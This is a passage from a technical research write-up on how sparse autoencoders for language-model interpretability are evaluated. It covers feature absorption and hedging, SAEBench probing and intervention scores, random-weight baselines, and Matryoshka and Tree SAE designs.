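| Original sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
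| Original sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |

The last column gives the smallest difference in score, with one run per SAE, at which we can be 95% confident that two SAEs differ. At k = 1, the larger set of datasets makes this difference about nine times smaller. The score still had trouble distinguishing SAEs that differ only slightly. Among four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, each trained three times, the choice of variant explained only about a quarter of the variation in the sae-probes score at k = 1 and k = 5.

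Low noise makes the score repeatable but not necessarily valid. The tests against known features used plain k-sparse probing, so the correlations with GT-MCC are not results for sae-probes.

Absorption is most visible at k = 1, and a larger k gradually hides it. Suppose a latent would match a label perfectly if one child, which accounts for a fifth of the positives, had not absorbed it. Its balanced accuracy at k = 1 is 0.90. If this happened in ten of the 113 datasets, average accuracy would fall by about 0.009, which is more than the smallest reliable difference at k = 1. At k = 2 the probe could eliminate the loss by adding the child's latent, and at k = 5 it could compensate for up to four children per label.

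The score on the Gemma Scope SAE rose from 0.763 at k = 1 to 0.780 at k = 2 and 0.800 at k = 5. Absorption might explain some of this increase, but splitting would have the same effect, and we shouldn't expect any single latent to detect entailment. Kantamneni and colleagues mostly used k = 16, to keep the probes easy to interpret and perhaps reduce overfitting, and k = 128, for better performance. At k = 128, a probe could combine a parent's latent with dozens of its children's.

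They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random positive above a random negative. For the fully absorbed latent above, the AUC at k = 1 is also 0.90. Under partial absorption it is 1.00, because even a weak activation on the child ranks above the zeros on the negatives. AUC therefore misses partial absorption even with a single latent.

One of their examples shows a latent with a large gap that the English test set did not reveal. On a task of detecting the phrase "living room", the latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English prompts but only 0.64 on French ones, and it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. This could be splitting by language, if a separate latent represents the French phrase, or absorption, if a latent for something more specific has taken over the concept in French. Finding out would require checking which latents do fire on the French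 phrase.

### Scores based on interventions

SAEBench also has three scores that change latents and measure the effect. Unlike probing, these scores depend on the decoder directions as well as on when the latents fire, and all three collapsed when Chanin shuffled those directions. Absorption could affect each score, but the audit doesn't test for it, so the examples below are inferences from how the scores work.

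**Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR)** starts with a biased classifier. For example, researchers train a probe to predict profession on data in which profession and gender always go together, so the probe can rely on either. They then switch off the N latents most associated with gender. The score is how much this raises the probe's accuracy on balanced data, as a fraction of the gap between the biased probe and one trained without the bias. If a "waitress" latent has absorbed "female", switching off the main gender latent leaves the gender information intact in texts about waitresses. Switching off the "waitress" latent too removes that information, but also information about the profession.

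**Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP)** uses a group of related classes, such as four professions, with a probe for each. Researchers switch off the N latents that matter most to one probe, then subtract the average damage to the other probes from the damage to the intended one. Absorption could raise or lower this score. If "midwife" has absorbed "nurse", switching off the nurse latent does less damage to the nurse probe, which lowers the score. But if nurses and surgeons share a parent concept, "medical work", switching off its latent could damage both probes when there is no absorption. Absorption puts a copy of the parent concept in both the nurse and surgeon latents, so the damage is easier to confine to one class and the score may rise.

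**RAVEL** tests whether editing latents can change one fact about an entity without changing others. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which researchers learn which latents to copy from the activation for "Tokyo" into the one for "Paris" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French. The score averages how often the intended attribute changes and how often the others stay the same. If the latent for Paris has absorbed both "in France" and "French-speaking", no choice of latents can replace one without the other. The general latent for France would already be inactive on "Paris", so switching it off would do nothing. Of the three scores, RAVEL seems the most likely to fall because of absorption itself.

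Chanin recommends against using SCR and TPP. Their correlations with the truth measures across the 35 SAEs were erratic:

| Score | GT-MCC, N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 500 | GT-F1, N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR, frequent features | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 | 0.41 | −0.34 | −0.42 |
| TPP, frequent features | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 | −0.69 | −0.57 | −0.49 |
| TPP, rare features (control) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 | −0.03 | 0.36 | 0.25 |

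At the standard N = 10, TPP is unrelated to GT-MCC on the features the SAEs should have learned, but correlates with it on the features they should not have learned. SCR looks better at N = 10, but it ranked the perfect oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. At N = 500, SAEs with better decoders tended to get worse SCR scores.

TPP and SCR also failed on Gemma-2-2B. Chanin trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them throughout training. TPP at N = 50 and above fell during training for all four SAEs, and SCR at N = 10 fell for two. At N = 10, repeated runs of TPP on the same SAE varied by 39% of the mean score.

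SCR's correlation with GT-MCC at N = 10 also ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin changed how the synthetic features fire. This is weaker evidence against SCR than the oracle's poor ranking, which is reason enough for doubt on its own. Each correlation comes from only five trained SAEs, and rank correlations from so few can vary widely by chance.

RAVEL did better, with a combined score that varied by only 0.2% between runs and rose during training. But it needs a real language model that can answer questions about cities, so Chanin couldn't test it against known features.

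### Random baselines

A score can also be tested on an SAE that should do badly. Korznikov and colleagues trained three versions of such an SAE, each with some weights kept at or near their random starting values. In the first, the decoder directions are frozen, and in the second, the encoder directions are. In the third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

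On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, these baselines scored close to normal SAEs. In the headline comparison, they scored 0.69 on sparse probing with one latent, against 0.72 for normal SAEs, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. They also scored 0.87 against 0.90 on how well a language model could describe what the latents respond to. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high scores on these evaluations don't show that an SAE has learned the model's features. They argue that with more than 70,000 latents, some will correlate with almost any label by chance.

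The conclusion is sound, but the baselines are less limited than the word "random" suggests. Probing doesn't use the decoder, so the encoder can still learn good detectors when the decoder is frozen. A soft-frozen decoder can also change considerably. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a concept. That is higher than the decoder cosine of 0.52 between the S probe and Gemma Scope's "starts with S" latent, which looks like a first-letter detector. On RAVEL, soft-frozen SAEs matched normal ones, while SAEs with fully frozen decoders scored 0.57 to 0.62, compared with about 0.73 for normal SAEs.

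Chanin describes these results as complementary to his own. His audit includes a stricter control, an SAE with entirely random weights and a threshold set to match the original SAE's L0. The random SAE scored 0.745 on sae-probes, clearly below the trained SAE's 0.881 but far above the 0.50 expected from guessing. Chanin warns that someone could mistake it for a weak but meaningful SAE.

On one-latent probing, normal SAEs scored at most 0.07 higher than partly random ones. Absorbing a fifth of a label's examples can lower that label's score by 0.10. A normal SAE with widespread absorption could therefore score no better than a partly random one, and the score alone wouldn't show why.

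Korznikov and colleagues also ran a synthetic test, which shows that an SAE can fail to learn most features even when there is no hierarchy to absorb, so not every bad match is due to absorption. They used 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions and gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents and the correct L0. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three features with a cosine above 0.8, while a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. When frequencies varied as they do in practice, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. This is a harder problem than SynthSAEBench because the directions overlap much more in 100 dimensions.

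### The absorption score remains unaudited

Chanin left SAEBench's absorption score out of the audit because it diagnoses one specific failure and doesn't measure overall quality. That is a fair reason not to rank SAEs by it. But as a result, the audit didn't test whether the score measures absorption correctly, which synthetic data could be used to check.

The ablation score can't run on SynthSAEBench, because the synthetic model has no output for a latent to affect. The projection score can, since it needs only activations, labels and a probe. For any parent and child, one could calculate how much the child's latent writes along the parent's true direction, and compare this with the score from a trained probe. Computing the score again with the true direction in place of the probe would separate errors in the probe from errors in the scoring rule. Data without parent-child trees would show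 how high the score gets from incidental contributions and from latents that are silent for reasons other than absorption.

With 4,096 latents, the SAEs have none for the children of most grandchildren, so absorption can't occur in those parent-child pairs. A test would have to include wider SAEs or use only pairs in which both parent and child have a recognisable latent. The second option would exclude parents whose latents have disappeared altogether, and such parents may be common here because so few parents fire alone.

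## What happens to probe scores when training reduces absorption

If absorption stops a concept's main latent from firing on some of the concept's examples, training an SAE to absorb less should raise that latent's probe score. Several SAE designs aim to reduce absorption, so we can test this. The fairest comparisons use the same model, width and L0, because all three can affect both the absorption score and the probe score.

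### Nested prefixes

Matryoshka SAEs, the design proposed in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the usual encoder and decoder but change the training loss. The latents have a fixed order, and the loss adds up the errors of several reconstructions, each using only the first m latents:

loss = Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

(This omits a further term, which discourages dead latents.) In the main experiments, m takes the values 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. BatchTopK selects the active latents from the whole dictionary, and each prefix has to reconstruct the input using only the active latents it contains.

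Suppose the latent for "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 and the latent for "short" comes much later. If the S latent doesn't fire on "short", the first prefix's reconstruction lacks the letter's direction, and the later latent can't supply it there. In the two-feature model, suppose the first prefix contains only the parent's latent and the second contains both, with a sparsity penalty λ on each prefix. On an input with both features, absorption of degree δ lowers each penalty by λδ but adds δ² to the first prefix's error. The net change in the loss, δ² − 2λδ, is lowest at δ = λ. With λ = 0.05, the degree of absorption that minimizes the loss is therefore 0.05, compared with 1 in an ordinary SAE.

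This protection works only if the parent's latent is in an earlier prefix than the child's. If both are among the roughly 35,000 latents that only the full dictionary uses, nothing discourages absorption. Consistent with this, absorption was higher with three prefixes than with five, and slightly lower with ten. However, using ten prefixes preserved the language model's predictions much less well.

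The paper also follows the concept of female words in a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", and a separate "Lily" latent fired instead. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents and the same average sparsity avoided this absorption. It had separate latents for both names, and its latent for female names still fired on both.

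### Matryoshka and BatchTopK at equal L0

The main comparison uses layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Both designs had 65,536 latents and trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. Both also set L0 directly, so it matches closely. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Main latents per letter | 3 | 1 |
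| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Absorption fell by about 90%, while reconstruction worsened by two percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues found the same trade-off with SAEBench. Matryoshka SAEs had the best absorption scores of the seven designs but ranked fifth on reconstruction at an L0 below 100.

Probe scores also improved. On SAEBench's 35 original probing tasks, Matryoshka SAEs beat BatchTopK SAEs at all five L0 values from 20 to 320. If each comparison were a coin toss, Matryoshka SAEs would win all five about 3% of the time. Both papers give the probe scores only as plots, but Karvonen and colleagues describe the scores of all their SAEs as falling within a narrow range. They report that Matryoshka SAEs lead by 30% to 40% on absorption. The gain in probing is therefore much smaller than the fall in absorption.

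To estimate roughly how large the gain could have been, suppose that the probing labels were absorbed as much as first letters and that the probe missed every absorbed example. Reducing absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 would then recover 44% of the positives. Accuracy would rise by 0.09 if a fifth of the test examples were positive, and by 0.22 if half were. Both gains are well above 0.035, the smallest reliable difference between single runs in Chanin's audit.

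### Why probing gains less

One reason is that the absorption score uses labels for first letters, while the probing tasks use labels for professions, product reviews, natural languages, programming languages and news topics. Nobody has measured how much BatchTopK SAEs absorb the concepts in the probing tasks.

SAEBench's averaging over tokens may matter even more. It averages each latent's activation over all the tokens in a text, up to 128, and fits the probe to the averages. Suppose a latent for French has an activation of 1 on 70% of French tokens but doesn't fire on the other 30% because latents for common words have absorbed it. Its average is 0.70 on French texts and zero on English ones, so a one-latent probe can still classify every text correctly. Absorption would have to affect most of a text to lower this probe's accuracy.

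Labels on individual words don't have this problem. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues built such a test from sentences tagged with parts of speech, such as plural nouns and determiners. These concepts are parents of many more specific ones, so absorption should affect them strongly. SAEBench's absorption evaluation also produces a one-latent probe score for first letters. This score allows the most direct comparison available with the absorption score, because both concern the same labels. Chanin and colleagues plot it in an appendix but don't comment on the result.

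Even on first letters, reduced absorption would not fully explain a higher one-latent score. BatchTopK SAEs needed three main latents per letter, while Matryoshka SAEs needed only one. A probe limited to one BatchTopK latent therefore loses whatever the other two contribute. Those two may come from ordinary splitting, or they may be absorbing latents that were counted as main ones under the F1 rule.

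### Feature hedging

Reducing absorption can also damage latents by making hedging worse. In hedging, a narrow SAE mixes correlated features in one latent. This can happen with any two correlated features, even if they aren't parent and child.

The reason is that a latent can reduce the reconstruction error by including a guess about the missing feature. Take a latent that fires at 1 whenever feature f₁ is present, and suppose that f₂ has no latent. The error is lowest when the SAE's offset contains f₂ in proportion to how often it occurs without f₁, and the latent's decoder direction adds the difference

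P(f₂ | f₁) − P(f₂ | no f₁).

This simple calculation predicts what Chanin and colleagues found when they trained SAEs with a single latent:

| Relation between f₁ and f₂ | P(f₂ given f₁) | P(f₂ without f₁) | Predicted amount of f₂ | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | None |
| f₂ is a child of f₁ | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | About 0.25 |
| Positively correlated | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Positive with a weak sparsity penalty, none with a strong one |
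| Negatively correlated | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.10 | Negative |

The trained value for the child is a little higher than predicted, probably because the encoder also tilts towards f₂, so the latent fires more strongly when f₂ is present. When Chanin and colleagues gave the SAE two latents, it learned both features correctly in the two correlated cases.

Hedging can produce a perfect absorption score of zero. In the two-feature model, the hedged parent latent fires at 1.21 when the child is present, and its decoder direction has a cosine of 0.97 with the parent's. It contributes 1.17 along the parent's direction, more than the 1 in the input. SAEBench's fractional rule gives a token a score of zero when the main latents supply at least the whole projection, as they do here.

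The match with a label can still get worse. In the positively correlated case, 250 of 1,000 inputs contain f₁ and another 75 contain f₂ alone. If the hedged latent also fires on those 75, its recall is perfect but its precision is 0.77, which gives an F1 of 0.87. That is slightly worse than the 0.89 of a parent's latent that has lost a fifth of its examples to absorption. A probe can avoid these false positives by setting a higher cutoff, but this gets harder as more features mix into the latent, because several weak contributions can add up to as much activation as f₁ itself.

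The effect of negative correlation between two features is easy to mistake for absorption. The latent fires less strongly when both features are present, as a partially absorbed latent does, even though neither feature implies the other.

### Why early prefixes are exposed

The first prefix of a Matryoshka SAE has to work almost like a narrow SAE, so it should be prone to hedging. Chanin and colleagues tested the effect of width on ordinary SAEs. If a latent contains part of another feature, it should lose that part once the feature gets its own latent. They therefore added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and measured how much the older decoder directions changed along the directions of the new latents, minus the same quantity for 64 random directions.

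By this measure, hedging was far greater in SAEs with 4,096 or fewer latents, but it was still present at 65,536. The first prefix in the main Matryoshka experiments has 2,048 latents. In a smaller test, Chanin and colleagues added a single latent, which came to represent links to CSS style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most along the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute often used in such links.

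In the Matryoshka design, the errors of the larger prefixes normally affect how the earlier latents train. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* tested a variant in which each group of latents learned only from the error of its own prefix. At low L0, this reduced absorption further but made sparse probing worse. The same change produced hedging in the toy model of Chanin and colleagues, which could explain the lower probe scores. The variant also preserved the language model's predictions less well, so it may instead have scored lower because it lost some information.

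### Balancing the two effects

Absorption adds a negative component of the child to the parent's encoder direction, and hedging adds a positive one. Chanin and colleagues tried to make the two cancel by giving each prefix of the dictionary its own weight in the loss. Setting every weight to zero except the full dictionary's gives an ordinary SAE, and setting them all equal gives a standard Matryoshka SAE.

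The toy model had one parent feature and three child features, each present on 15% of the parent's inputs. The first prefix contained only the parent's latent. Absorption occurred when this prefix had no weight, and hedging occurred when it alone determined how the parent's latent trained. At a weight of 0.25, the two effects nearly cancelled. Training started from the correct solution, so the experiment shows whether training preserves that solution, but not whether training would reach it from a random start.

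A single weight can't balance every child when the children occur at different rates. With children present on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs, the best weight was about 0.17, but even then the parent's latent contained a little of the most common child, and the rarest child was still slightly absorbed.

On Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues used prefixes of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents and kept L0 at 40. They gave the full dictionary a weight of 1 and multiplied the weight by a constant for each smaller prefix. With a multiplier of 0.75, the weights are 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1, from the smallest prefix to the largest. They trained ten SAEs for each multiplier.

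Sparse probing scores were highest at a multiplier of about 0.75, where they beat those of both ordinary SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs, and absorption was still low. This is better evidence than a comparison between unrelated designs, because the SAEs differ only in the weights and the ten runs reduce the effect of chance. The improvement from 0 to 0.75 is what we would expect if absorption lowers probe scores. The decline from 0.75 to 1 suggests that strong nesting also lowers them, and hedging is a plausible cause.

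*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* reached a different recommendation after testing SAEs trained with more weight on the larger prefixes. These SAEs predicted text about as well as BatchTopK SAEs but had more absorption, so the paper kept equal weights. Someone choosing by absorption score alone would also pick equal weights, even if putting more weight on the larger prefixes gave better probes.

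### Tree SAEs and other designs

Cao and colleagues build the hierarchy into the SAE. Their Tree SAE assigns latents to parents during training, and a child latent can fire only if its parent does. The loss also requires each level, together with the levels above it, to reconstruct the input. A child latent therefore can't turn its assigned parent off completely, but it can still reduce the parent's activation, and a latent elsewhere in the tree can still absorb the concept. If the latent for "short" belongs to a parent for measurements, a "starts with S" latent doesn't have to fire when the "short" latent does.

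Cao and colleagues compared SAE designs on GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 latents and L0 values from 32 to 80. At equal L0, Tree and Matryoshka SAEs had similar absorption, and both had clearly less than TopK SAEs. Tree SAEs also reconstructed activations better than the other two. With about 6,000 latents, Tree SAEs also had less absorption than Matryoshka SAEs.

The evaluation doesn't include k-sparse probing, so it doesn't show whether lower absorption led to better probes. Its hierarchy score uses linear probes only to estimate each child latent's direction, then tests whether the parent's and child's decoder directions are among the five closest to that estimate. This measures whether the two latents are related, not whether either matches a human label.

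Tree SAEs also had more dead latents than the other designs, which may have lowered their absorption, as with the ReLU SAEs in SAEBench's beta release. Comparing designs by their number of live latents would show whether it did.

The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs on GPT-2 is uncertain, because Dalili and Mahdavi found the reverse on first letters with SAEs of similar width. Their SAEs had an L0 of 120 and they used different thresholds, and either difference could explain the disagreement. Their SASA design did better on both absorption and classification, but its grouping of latents also changes things other than absorption.

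Other comparisons don't hold L0 equal. Cao and colleagues also tested Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to explain what the earlier ones left over. These had more absorption than TopK SAEs but the best reconstruction. Their L0 varied by input, up to a fixed maximum, so the two designs may have differed in sparsity.

In SAEBench, ReLU SAEs had the worst absorption of any design, yet those with 65k latents and an L0 above 200 had the highest one-latent probe scores. Most of the SAEs they beat had a lower L0, so sparsity could explain much of their lead. But they also beat the other designs at high L0, which is hard to explain if absorption is the main influence on these scores. The differences at high L0 may be small enough to be noise, though.

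### What else changes with the design

Besides reducing absorption, Matryoshka training makes latents share less information with one another. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* measured this by training a second, smaller SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The smaller SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions of the largest BatchTopK SAE but only 42% for the Matryoshka SAE. Ordinary SAEs often have latents for combinations such as "red triangle", and having fewer of these latents could improve probes for "red" even if absorption stayed the same.

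Two designs with equal L0 can also use their active latents differently. In a Matryoshka SAE with 36,864 latents and an L0 of 32, an average of 22 active latents came from the first 2,304, leaving about ten from the remaining 34,560, which should represent the more specific concepts. Absorption may be low partly because specific latents fire less often and have fewer chances to take over a parent's direction. Checking that the child concepts still have good latents of their own would rule out the possibility that the SAE reduced absorption by representing fewer of them.

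Chance differences between training runs add to the difficulty. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting doesn't guarantee that the same useful latents appear in every run or at every L0. Of Chanin's four Matryoshka variants, a different one had the best original one-latent probing score for each of the three training seeds. A small gain in a single run is therefore weak evidence that a change in training helped. The sae-probes score distinguished BatchTopK from Matryoshka SAEs better throughout training, so it would be a better choice for measuring large differences between designs.

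The ten-seed experiment on prefix weights would be a good starting point for a more direct test. For each part of speech, one could measure the one-latent probe score and count the words that the main latent misses because another latent has replaced it. If absorption lowers the score, the parts of speech whose absorption falls most as the weights change should also show the largest gains in probe score.
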